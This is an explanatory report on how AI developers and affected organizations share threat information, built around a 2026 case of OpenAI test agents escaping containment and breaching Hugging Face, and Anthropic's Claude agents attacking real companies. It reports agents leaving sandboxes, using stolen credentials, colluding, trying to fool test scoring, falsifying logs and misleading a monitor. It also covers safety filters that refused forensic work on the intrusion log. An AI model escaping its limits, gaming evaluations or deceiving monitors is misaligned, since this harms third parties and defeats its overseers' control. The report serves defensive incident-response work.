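# Sharing threat intelligence between AI developers and the organizations their agents affect

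## How security teams share threat information, and why AI agents raise a new question

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many actions to complete a task with little human direction. When an agent breaks into someone else's computer systems, the evidence is split between two organizations. The AI developer, meaning the company that trains the model, may hold the task the agent received, the commands it issued and the text it produced. The affected organization, whose systems the agent entered without permission, holds the traces of the intrusion, such as connections, logins, opened files and stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events from one such intrusion in July 2026 into the company's platform for hosting AI models. Hugging Face did not know which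 model had produced the events, but OpenAI did, because its own models had broken out of an internal test, as OpenAI (2026) announced five days later.

Security teams already share evidence about human attackers through channels built for that purpose. Whether those channels should also carry reports about AI agents, including agents run by legitimate laboratories, depends a good deal on what the channels were designed to do.

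### Who passes warnings to whom

Threat intelligence is information about attacks and attackers that helps others detect or prevent them. The aim of sharing it is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase that Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) borrow from the security specialist Tony Sager in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The handbook gives a hypothetical example of a retailer that loses millions of card numbers and does not reveal how the thieves got in. Within weeks, the same method works on several other retailers.

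Much of this exchange goes through CERTs and ISACs. A CERT, or computer emergency response team, receives incident reports and passes on warnings, often for a whole country. Legal texts usually call it a CSIRT, or computer security incident response team, because "CERT" is a registered mark of Carnegie Mellon University, according to CERT.at (2023), Austria's national team. The European Union's main cybersecurity law, the *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), requires every member country to designate or set up such teams. EnCaViBS's *The Tasks of a CSIRT under NIS 1 and NIS 2* (2023) sets out their legal duties, which include monitoring threats and incidents at national level and sending early warnings to the organizations the law covers. If one of those organizations asks, the team must also help it monitor its own network in near real time.

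Johnson and colleagues sketch how this works in practice. US-CERT, then the national cybersecurity team of the United States, learns from several sources that a foreign group controls servers inside the country and is using them to attack American companies. It identifies the targets, notices that most are in aviation, and tells their security teams which web addresses and malware to look for. Some of the companies find the attackers and send back new traces of their activity. US-CERT removes the companies' names and passes the traces to other companies.

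An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis center, is a membership organization that companies in one sector use to exchange threat intelligence. The National Council of ISACs, which coordinates these centers in the United States, has 28 member organizations. The aviation center admits trusted private aviation companies from around the world. Such groups often vet their members, charge fees and ask for non-disclosure agreements, which helps companies feel comfortable admitting that they have been attacked. Denise Anderson, who runs the health sector's center, recalled at a conference covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that in the early days of the financial sector's center, banks would not attach their names to the information they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. Members shared more once they could see who else was doing so.

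A national CERT typically serves a territory, while an ISAC serves its members. This matters for AI agents because a developer whose agent gets into a hospital's network is not a hospital and has no obvious place in the health sector's ISAC. The US government has proposed an AI-ISAC, which would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### What they send

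The smallest unit of information that security teams exchange is the indicator, an observable trace of an intrusion such as a hostname, a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents), an account name or a stolen credential. Johnson and colleagues define it slightly more broadly, as anything technical that suggests an attack is coming, is under way or may already have succeeded. Their examples include the subject line of a malicious email.

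Security people call an attacker's methods TTPs, for tactics, techniques and procedures, in descending order of generality. A tactic might be stealing passwords. A technique is a way of doing that, such as sending staff to a fake login page, and a procedure is the detailed steps one group follows. A firewall can check a domain name against a list in an instant, but an attacker can register a new domain almost as quickly. Methods are harder to check for automatically, but information about them stays useful longer because they take more effort to change.

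STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for describing all of this so that machines can read it. The standards body OASIS approved the current version in June 2021, developing it from specifications that the US Department of Homeland Security had contributed, as OASIS (2021) recounts. A STIX report is a graph, with things as its points and relationships as its lines. The example in OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression* has a campaign against a bank, a line from the campaign to the group responsible, and another from the group to the malware it uses. Further lines run from the malware to the domain it contacts and to a known attack technique, and an indicator points to the malware. (How well an AI agent fits into such a graph is a question for later.)

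STIX is a format for threat reports, and TAXII is a protocol for sending them between computers. OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2020) specifies how one program requests threat information from another over the network and how the other responds. MISP is open-source software that security teams run to store indicators, link related ones and exchange them with other teams' installations. A team that uses MISP doesn't have to write STIX by hand or think much about the format.

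People also need to know what they may do with a report once they have it. For this they use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of four labels that state how far a recipient may pass a report on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the definitions. They come to this in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, version 2.0:

| Label | Who may have the information |
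|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know, in the recipient's organization and among its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A sender who wants to keep an amber report away from clients can label it TLP:AMBER+STRICT. For a national CERT, "clients" includes the organizations it serves, so an amber report sent to a CERT can be shared quite widely. Anyone who wants to share a report more widely than its label allows must ask the source first. The labels are a convention among people who trust one another, with no encryption or legal classification to enforce them.

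### From one company's discovery to another's block list

An ordinary case, built from the steps that Johnson and colleagues describe, begins when an airline employee opens an email attachment and the laptop starts behaving oddly. The security team runs the attachment on an isolated machine and sees it contact a domain that nobody at the airline has reason to visit, which makes the domain an indicator.

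Before sharing anything, the team removes the employee's name and the airline's internal network addresses, since these would help an attacker more than they would help a peer. It then writes a STIX record with the domain, the time of the sighting, a note that the malware takes its instructions from that domain, and how confident the team is. It labels the record TLP:GREEN and uploads it to the aviation ISAC's server. Another member with better malware analysts may analyze the sample, find two more domains and add them.

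At a second airline, software collects the new records over TAXII. It verifies that nobody has altered them, extracts the domains, ranks them by how much the airline trusts the source, and checks the label to see who may receive the records. It then sends the firewall a rule that blocks the airline's laptops from reaching the domain. The software also searches old logs for the domain, because a laptop that contacted it last week may already have the malware. If the domain later turns out to be harmless, the first airline withdraws the record.

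Not every recipient would block at once. Johnson and colleagues note that some organizations tolerate occasionally blocking a legitimate site, while others care so much about keeping their services running that they respond to a match only by monitoring it. Recipients also weigh how much they trust the sender, so an indicator from an unknown source may wait until someone has checked it. A domain name alone does not show whether it should be blocked, so the recipient is relying on someone else's judgment that the activity was hostile.

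### Why software flaws travel separately

If the attachment had worked because of a previously unknown bug in a word processor, the airline would have reported the bug privately to the software's maker instead of posting the details to a hundred other companies. This process, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, lets the maker fix a flaw before it becomes public. *Vulnerability Disclosure*, an explainer from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, notes that those affected need time to find a patch or another solution before publication. Under Article 12 of the NIS 2 Directive (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), each EU country names one of its CERTs as a trusted intermediary for the process.

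The two channels need nearly opposite handling. The maker of a flawed product can end the problem for everyone with a patch, but until then, each extra person who knows about the flaw is a risk. No one can patch an attacker's conduct, and defenders want news of it shared quickly and widely while the attacker is still using the same servers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the two channels apart even for AI. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains how companies can report AI-related security incidents, but directs unpublished demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw to a separate disclosure page.

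A misbehaving AI agent resembles both an intruder and a faulty product. Unlike a burglar, it has a maker, who can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. Reporting the misbehavior to the developer helps the developer, but does much less for an organization whose credentials the agent copied. That organization needs to know which credentials to cancel and what to search for in its logs, even if the developer fixes the model. After the July intrusion, OpenAI had to both report the flaw its models had exploited to the software's maker and contact the owners of other services on which the models had used exposed credentials.

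### Three kinds of agent activity

"An AI agent attacked us" can describe quite different events, and the people who need to hear about them differ too.

In the most familiar case, a customer uses a model to attack someone. The customer picks the target and the agent does some or most of the work. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the prompts and the account behind them, and the target sees the resulting traffic. If the attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can run on their own machines, the developer sees nothing. The attacker is chiefly responsible, though people can argue about how difficult the developer should have made it to misuse the model. The target, other likely targets and the police need to know about the attack. So do other AI developers, since an attacker who loses one account can open another with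 a competitor. Existing threat intelligence handles most of this fairly well, because attackers who use language models still leave traces such as domains, accounts and habits.

In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of an agent that a company runs for a legitimate purpose, such as answering email. The outsider might do this by hiding instructions in a message the agent will read. The company is best placed to detect the hijacking because it can compare what the agent did with what its staff asked for. The developer may see part of the exchange, while the affected organization sees only requests from a legitimate business, perhaps one it deals with every day. The outsider is to blame for the attack, though the company may have given the agent too much access. The company needs to learn of the hijacking first because it can stop the agent. The affected organization needs to know what the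 agent accessed or changed, and if the attack exploited a flaw in the agent software, the software's maker should be told through vulnerability disclosure.

Security teams have dealt with similar situations before. In another scenario from Johnson and colleagues, criminals take over a server at one company and use it to attack a business partner. The partner notices strange traffic, traces it to the first company and reports it. The first company isolates the server and finds the flaw that let the criminals in. Each company held part of the record, and they combined the parts quickly because a contract already specified the contacts and the procedure.

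An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker being involved. A laboratory, or an evaluator (an organization that tests a model's abilities, inside or outside the company that made it), gives an agent a goal, and the agent pursues it into systems that belong to somebody else. The organization running the test can see the most, including which model was used, what it was told to do, which safeguards were off and, if the logs are good, every command. An outside evaluator may have those logs when the developer has none. Whoever set the task and built the confinement that failed is responsible, but if that was an outside evaluator, the developer that supplied the model may share some of the responsibility. The affected organization needs to know what happened, along with anyone whose accounts the agent used on the way and the maker of any software it exploited. Other laboratories running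 similar tests would also benefit from knowing, since their agents might escape the same way.

These three may look much the same in the affected organization's logs. Hugging Face could see that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion. It wrote that the model might have been a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, and both possibilities involved an attacker. It reported the intrusion to the police, which was sensible given what it knew. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent, and it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

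### A system for hostile outsiders

Johnson and colleagues define a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm, including through unauthorized access to an information system. The definition does not require intent, so it covers a test agent that accidentally accesses someone else's database.

The assumption of hostility appears in the working details. Johnson and colleagues define threat actors as individuals and groups, and they recommend recording an actor's motives. CISA's checklist for AI incidents has a section headed "Attribution and malicious actor profile", with entries for the attacker's identity, the attacker's tools and any attempt to cover tracks. Information can be marked as confirmed to relate to malicious activity or as unconfirmed, but there is no option for confirmed activity that was not malicious. A laboratory reporting its own agent would have to enter itself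 as the attacker. The checklist also has entries for a model's name, version and developer, which would be very useful, but they come under a heading for *affected* AI systems, as though the model were the target.

CISA also places "AI safety topics" outside the playbook's scope, and gives risks to life, health, property and the environment as examples. If an agent leaves its test and breaks into a company, the break-in is a security incident by its effects and arguably a safety failure by its cause, so a cautious lawyer could read that exclusion either way. The scheme is voluntary and CISA welcomes reports with some fields left blank, so a laboratory could still report the incident, though the form would give it little help.

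Some threat-sharing habits would get in the way when the threat is a laboratory's runaway agent. Johnson and colleagues explain that a community may mark information as under investigation and forbid members even to look up a suspicious hostname, in case the lookup tips off the attacker. This is good practice against a criminal group, but alerting the people behind a runaway agent is the fastest way to stop it. Removing names before passing on a report causes a similar problem. It protects a company that is embarrassed about a break-in, but an affected organization that receives an anonymous account of a test gone wrong still does not know whom to call.

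Systems for sharing threat information are not designed to receive reports from attackers, because attackers do not report their own intrusions. In all seven scenarios that Johnson and colleagues give, a target or a third party raises the alarm. An AI lab whose agent breaks into a system differs from the usual intruder because it has a legal department, a security team and a reputation to protect, and it may know within hours exactly what its agent did and to whom.

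A laboratory in that position can often telephone the affected organization directly, which will usually be quicker than sending a report through a CERT. This works only if the laboratory has noticed that its agent got out and can tell whose systems it reached. If it has not noticed, the affected organization has only traces of the agent's activity and no reason to suspect a laboratory. The two probably don't know each other and lack the agreed contacts that helped the business partners in the NIST scenario. A shared channel would be most useful in this case, because a CERT that received traces from one side and an account of a failed test from the other could match them.

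## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: how two investigations found each other

On July 17, 2026, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether a break-in that Hugging Face had announced the day before affected any of OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the break-in. They found out three days later, only because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about something else.

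### From the break-in to the match

The fullest chronology is in the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, which gives times in UTC. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage. On July 8, some of the agents left their test environment and reached the public internet. They were looking for material related to their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might host it.

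Early on July 11, an agent extracted the first secrets from one of Hugging Face's production servers. By July 13, the agents had run their own code on 41 of these servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion on July 27, 2026, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a technical timeline by Hugo Larcher and three colleagues. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents first acted at 02:28 on July 9 and last acted at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team had cut network access.

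When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it knew how the intruder had got in and had already gone to the police (the FBI, according to The Decoder). It had also noticed that the agent seemed to run on software built for security research, which in hindsight was a good clue. But the announcement gave no hostname, account name or other searchable indicator. A close reader at OpenAI would have learned that an agent had attacked Hugging Face over a weekend through a malicious dataset, but would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's logs, so OpenAI asked what any customer would ask.

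OpenAI's own investigation began at 12:03 on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged odd activity involving internal accounts. Agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's research infrastructure, but the alert had no visible connection to Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favorite detail of the incident.

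OpenAI told Hugging Face in a call on July 20 that its models were probably responsible, and announced it publicly the next day. Three days after the announcement, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) relayed a report of a ten-day delay. OpenAI's later chronology shows nine days between the first theft of production secrets and the call. More importantly, OpenAI seems not to have known about the incident during that time, which is a different failing from knowing and keeping quiet. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the delay.

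Luck also played a part. According to OpenAI, the activity that set off the July 19 alert was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, and some of it came from a third model. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there would have investigated if the agents had stopped on July 13.

### Three clues, each weak alone

The match rested on three overlaps between what the two companies had found.

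The first link between the two investigations was a pair of credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The replacement alone proves little, since Hugging Face was also replacing secrets widely as a precaution. Hugging Face had also identified these two as stolen, which is stronger evidence, but stolen credentials circulate, and two unconnected intruders can hold the same one. OpenAI writes only that this overlap made it possible that the companies were investigating the same incident.

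Hugging Face then reported that it had seen the hostname of OpenAI's package server, an internal machine that supplied software to the agents. The hostname was suspicious but not conclusive. OpenAI is a customer and publishes datasets on Hugging Face, so traces of its machines there could be innocent. They could also have come from an outsider who had broken into OpenAI and was using its server to reach Hugging Face.

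Both companies had also come across the same account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI refers to only as "Organization 1." The account belonged to a user of the service whose login details had leaked into a public archive of pasted text, where anyone could have found and used them.

Each of the three overlaps has an innocent explanation, but the incidents are unrelated only if all three explanations are true. To illustrate with an invented number, suppose each overlap had a 1 in 20 chance of occurring by coincidence. If the overlaps were independent, the chance of all three occurring by coincidence would be 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 8,000.

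The overlaps are not quite independent, though. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials in files from the Organization 1 account. A stranger who got into that account could have found them too, so a single coincidence would explain two of the overlaps. The hostname makes that much less likely, because a stranger with a leaked login has no particular reason to leave traces of OpenAI's internal server at Hugging Face. An outsider who had broken into OpenAI could still explain the overlaps. Only OpenAI could rule this out, because it had the logs of what its agents had done.

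The hostname and the account name were ordinary indicators. If Hugging Face had passed them to a trusted group on July 16, and OpenAI had belonged to that group and searched its logs, the companies could have made the match up to four days sooner. (Four days is an upper limit, since OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed either item.)

Hugging Face could also have bypassed the group and asked the hostname's owner directly, and the exchange on July 17 gave it an opportunity. But a company that thinks a criminal has attacked it has reasons to be careful about what it tells a customer, particularly if the criminal may be on the customer's server. It might be just as reluctant to name a customer in a warning to hundreds of other companies, some of which would block the hostname before investigating.

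An earlier match would have done little to protect Hugging Face, which had cut the agents off on July 13. OpenAI had more to gain, because its agents kept attacking its own infrastructure until July 19. The owners of the other accounts the agents had used would also have heard sooner, and the FBI would have known sooner that it wasn't looking for a criminal gang.

### What OpenAI had seen before July 11

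Sharing indicators after July 13 could only have helped with the cleanup. Preventing the break-in would have taken a warning from OpenAI, which had several signs of trouble in the weeks before.

| Sign of trouble | Days before the first theft of production secrets (July 11) | Days before the match (July 20) |
|---|---|---|
| May 26: agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts | 46 | 55 |
| June 27: an alert leads responders to the ExploitGym test | 14 | 23 |
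| July 5: responders find that agents have taken over the package server | 6 | 15 |

The events of May 26 came closest to a warning about Hugging Face in particular. Agents doing unrelated research found six Hugging Face access tokens (which work like passwords for software) that users had exposed in public. They used the tokens to create a repository, set up two small relay programs on Hugging Face's platform and request access to two restricted datasets. An agent had already used one exposed token on May 13 to look for a missing file. OpenAI could have sent Hugging Face the tokens and the names of the programs, and Hugging Face could have canceled the tokens and deleted the programs in minutes.

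That probably would not have prevented anything in July, because OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two episodes. A description of the agents' behavior might have helped more. The 14 tokens that agents picked up on July 10 were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. If Hugging Face had known in May that agents were looking for leaked tokens, it could have searched its public datasets for them, though OpenAI does not say how long those 14 had been there.

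All of this assumes that someone at OpenAI knew in May what the agents were doing. An internal team saw disallowed internet access around that time, but OpenAI has not said whether the team also saw the agents using Hugging Face accounts. If the team did not see that, OpenAI had nothing specific to pass on.

The alert on June 27 concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to see which machines respond. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package server to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. All of this information concerned OpenAI's internal network, so only OpenAI, not Hugging Face, could have acted on it directly. Other laboratories could have used a short warning to check their own tests, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

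Late on July 4 the agents overloaded the package server and it went down. The next day responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers a talk by OpenAI researchers at the Black Hat security conference, reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem and carried on. By then OpenAI had confirmed a compromise, and a description of it would have helped any laboratory that gave its agents similar software. Hugging Face would have learned something useful only if OpenAI had connected the July takeover to the events of May and asked which outside company the agents were likely to visit next.

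OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, explains that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the behavior another team had seen in May. Membership in an ISAC would not have fixed this failure to share information within the company, because responders can't warn other organizations about behavior they haven't heard about themselves.

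OpenAI is slightly inconsistent about these signals. It writes in the technical report that some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post, published the same day, that they "should have". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either. An earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the breach, since OpenAI did respond on July 5 and the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

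Other parts of the blog post support Constantin's headline better. OpenAI has since begun monitoring the written reasoning of agents in tests like this one, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An agent found the 14 tokens at 09:41 on July 10, about 19 hours before the first theft of production secrets. If OpenAI had called Hugging Face during those hours with a list of the tokens, Hugging Face could have canceled them before the agents got any further. That call would have required someone at OpenAI to be watching, but no sharing center or standard format.

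### The flaw that OpenAI did report

OpenAI quickly shared one finding outside the company. The package server ran Artifactory, a JFrog product, and the agents had taken the server over through a flaw that JFrog did not know about. OpenAI's responders found the takeover on July 5 and reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6, ten days after the agents began exploiting it on June 26.

The process then worked much as it should. OpenAI reported further flaws as it found them during its investigation, and helped JFrog reproduce them and check the patches. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to the release notes for a new version of Artifactory, which list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Anyone who runs Artifactory can look up the version number and install the update.

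The agents' behavior got no such treatment. On July 6 OpenAI knew that agents in a test had seized administrator control of a server and kept it for more than a week. It mentions no report of this to anyone outside the company before July 20. The reason is probably habit more than secrecy. A security engineer who finds a software flaw knows whom to tell, what to report and what the recipient will do with it, but an engineer whose company's agent has misbehaved has no obvious person to tell. JFrog could not retrain the agent, and in early July OpenAI still regarded the matter as an infrastructure problem that it had solved.

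The problem remained unsolved. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and just after midnight on July 8, less than two days after responders had brought the rebuilt server online, agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI had fixed one flaw but had not addressed the agents' tendency to look for flaws. A report about that tendency would have stayed useful after JFrog's patch, just as information about a human attacker's methods stays useful longer than any one domain name the attacker uses.

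Several organizations could have used this information on July 6. JFrog could have warned customers who let AI agents use Artifactory. Other laboratories could have checked whether their agents had created accounts on shared servers. A national CERT could have passed the news to both groups, although it might have questioned why a company was reporting its own agent as an intruder.

### Modal, Organization 1 and two more services

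Hugging Face was the main organization affected, but not the only one. In an update on July 28, OpenAI wrote that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. The models relayed traffic and staged files through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. OpenAI added that agents in other tests had got into a few more accounts, and that it was still notifying the owners of the services.

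Modal's case shows how hard it can be to identify the affected organization. Modal rents out computing power, and one of its customers was running an application that anyone could reach without logging in. The agents took control of the application and launched part of the attack on Hugging Face from there. Modal has confirmed that its platform and the barriers between its customers were not compromised. The affected organization was therefore the customer, but Modal was the company that knew how to reach it.

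Hugging Face's logs would presumably have pointed to a Modal customer, who was another victim. An investigator with only those logs could easily have accused the wrong party. No company along the route could see both ends of the traffic, which is a reason to send such reports through someone who can ask several companies at once.

Organization 1 was in a similar position. The agents used one of its users' accounts from July 9 to July 13, and OpenAI found no sign of harm beyond that account. Keeping the company's name out of the public report spares it some embarrassment, but another organization that finds the same account in its own logs cannot tell that the activity is part of this incident. A TLP:AMBER report could have given the account's name to the people who needed it without making it public.

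### What other defenders heard, and when

Most security teams learned of the incident from the press and company blogs. OpenAI's first announcement gave little technical detail. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Hugging Face published its timeline, to which OpenAI contributed, three days later. OpenAI gave its Black Hat talk on August 5 and published the full report on August 26, 36 days after its first disclosure.

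Some of that delay made the account more accurate. On July 21 OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", and a week later it explained that it had never intended to release that model. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends Hugging Face's first notice because the company claimed no more than it knew at the time. Still, five weeks is a long wait for another laboratory whose agents might be doing the same thing. An early private report, marked as provisional and corrected later, would have helped that laboratory more than a polished one in late August.

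The existing channels did report the incident, but at second hand. Thailand's national CERT, ThaiCERT, published *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, which cites an article in the trade publication Dark Reading as its source and gives sensible advice about strong logins and limits on outgoing connections. The threat intelligence feed CraftedSignal lists OpenAI's test agent under the heading "Actor", so its subscribers may now see an evaluation that went wrong where they expect criminals and spies. There are better ways to encode such a case.

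### Hosted models that would not read the evidence

Hugging Face also had trouble using AI models to analyze its log of the intruder's actions. It first tried leading models that run on their developers' servers, but the developers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face did not name the models, but James identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus.

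The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. By its account, the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. So the refusals probably did not delay the match much, but a victim without the hardware or staff to run a large model might not have been able to do the analysis.

Hugging Face advises having such a model tested and ready before an attack. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's site, Boudier (2026) urges every corporate security team to do so immediately. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this advice because its business is hosting open models, but the problem it ran into was real. The company also said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

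Developers could also relax the filters for people they have vetted. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into such a program, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the incident. A company needs that access during a break-in, when vetting strangers is slow and risky. CERTs and ISACs already know who the security staff at their member organizations are, and could vouch for them in advance.

Some objections to hosted models remain even with vetting. Hugging Face saw an advantage in keeping the log, and the stolen credentials in it, on its own systems. If it had used a hosted model, it would have sent both to an AI developer while it did not know whose model had attacked it.

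### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its agents' records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, contained so much text that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

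They counted about 1,200 agents that had contacted one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* appeared a month earlier, and Hugging Face's account and the transcripts agree that the agents lost access on July 13.

METR's account of the motive differs from OpenAI's first one. On July 21 OpenAI wrote that the models had gone after the solutions to the test. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many of them had concluded that their tasks were impossible and hoped to fool the scoring. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, had also taken a fairly mild view of the intruder, saying that it "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported on July 29. An affected organization can use information about motive to decide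 which files to check first. A motive like this one also makes it less likely that customer data will turn up for sale.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer that draws on METR's data, quotes three agents that considered warning a human but reports that METR found no evidence that any agent tried.

METR found that some of the agents falsified their logs, which complicates any attempt to combine two companies' logs. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those examined, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small tests meant to deceive the automated scoring, not human readers, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, though perhaps the logs accurately recorded output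 that was itself false. Either way, a developer's log of its own agent is weaker evidence than it looks, and an affected organization should compare it with its own records before relying on it.

The investigation cannot establish who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI limited the scope to June 26 through July 13, and the two sides agreed to leave out the company's own investigation, the extent of the security compromise and the planned fixes. The investigation also did not assess whether the agents had used the same communication channel to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, because that was outside its scope. The accounts of the events of May, the July 19 alert and the match therefore come mostly from OpenAI, although Hugging Face was a party to the match and could have disputed OpenAI's account of it.

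OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR states that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a footnote, the researchers admit they knew their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Anyone who runs a voluntary reporting scheme will face the same pressure, because the companies that supply the information can stop supplying it.

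### OpenAI's new rules for raising the alarm

OpenAI has changed how it handles such signals internally. It aims for its monitoring system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior by an agent, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A new protocol will set out which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may stop a test or let it resume.

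These rules address the failures of May and June fairly directly. By June 27 the responders had established that the activity was real, but the test continued. Under the new rules they would be expected to pause it, if someone had classed a port sweep inside the research network as severe. In July, one team rebuilt a server without hearing that another had seen agents on the internet in May. The escalation protocol should make that kind of lapse less likely.

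OpenAI mentions people outside the company once, in a list of decisions that need a clear owner, which includes coordinating notices to affected parties "where appropriate". It sets no deadline for these notices and does not say whether an agent's use of somebody's leaked password requires one. It also does not mention CERTs, ISACs or other laboratories. If the same rules had been in force on May 26, OpenAI's security leaders would probably have heard about the six tokens, and they would have decided whether to tell Hugging Face.

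## The Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute incidents: telling those affected

Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but not who, whereas at least two of the organizations that Anthropic's agents entered in 2026 were unaware of the intrusion until Anthropic contacted them. In such cases, the affected organization has no investigation of its own to match with the developer's, so the developer has to find the incident in its own records, work out whose systems its agent reached, and persuade a stranger that the news is true.

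### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its old test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The main account of the search is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30.

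All three involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. The agents had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A few of them attacked real organizations. The safeguards that block hacking in the public versions of Claude were off, as is usual in such tests.

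In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious harm of the three incidents. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. One of those systems leaked credentials that let the agent into a security company's live database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

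These incidents occurred in 6 of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, Anthropic admits that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test records. In a hypothetical case where it reviewed a random 1 percent of the runs perfectly, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of finding at least one of the six.

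Better monitoring would help, but an agent can mislead a monitor. Anthropic later ran a Claude-based monitor over the record of the PyPI incident. It flagged only about 1 percent of the agent's actions, because the agent had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Without that written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This result should also worry OpenAI, which is counting on reading its agents' reasoning to catch the next escape.

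Anthropic's July search also missed an incident. On September 9, Anthropic (2026) reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The search had overlooked a set of records that also turned out to involve internet access, and Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

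About seven months passed between the January break-in and its discovery. Many companies delete their logs sooner than that, so the affected organizations may have had little left to compare with Anthropic's account.

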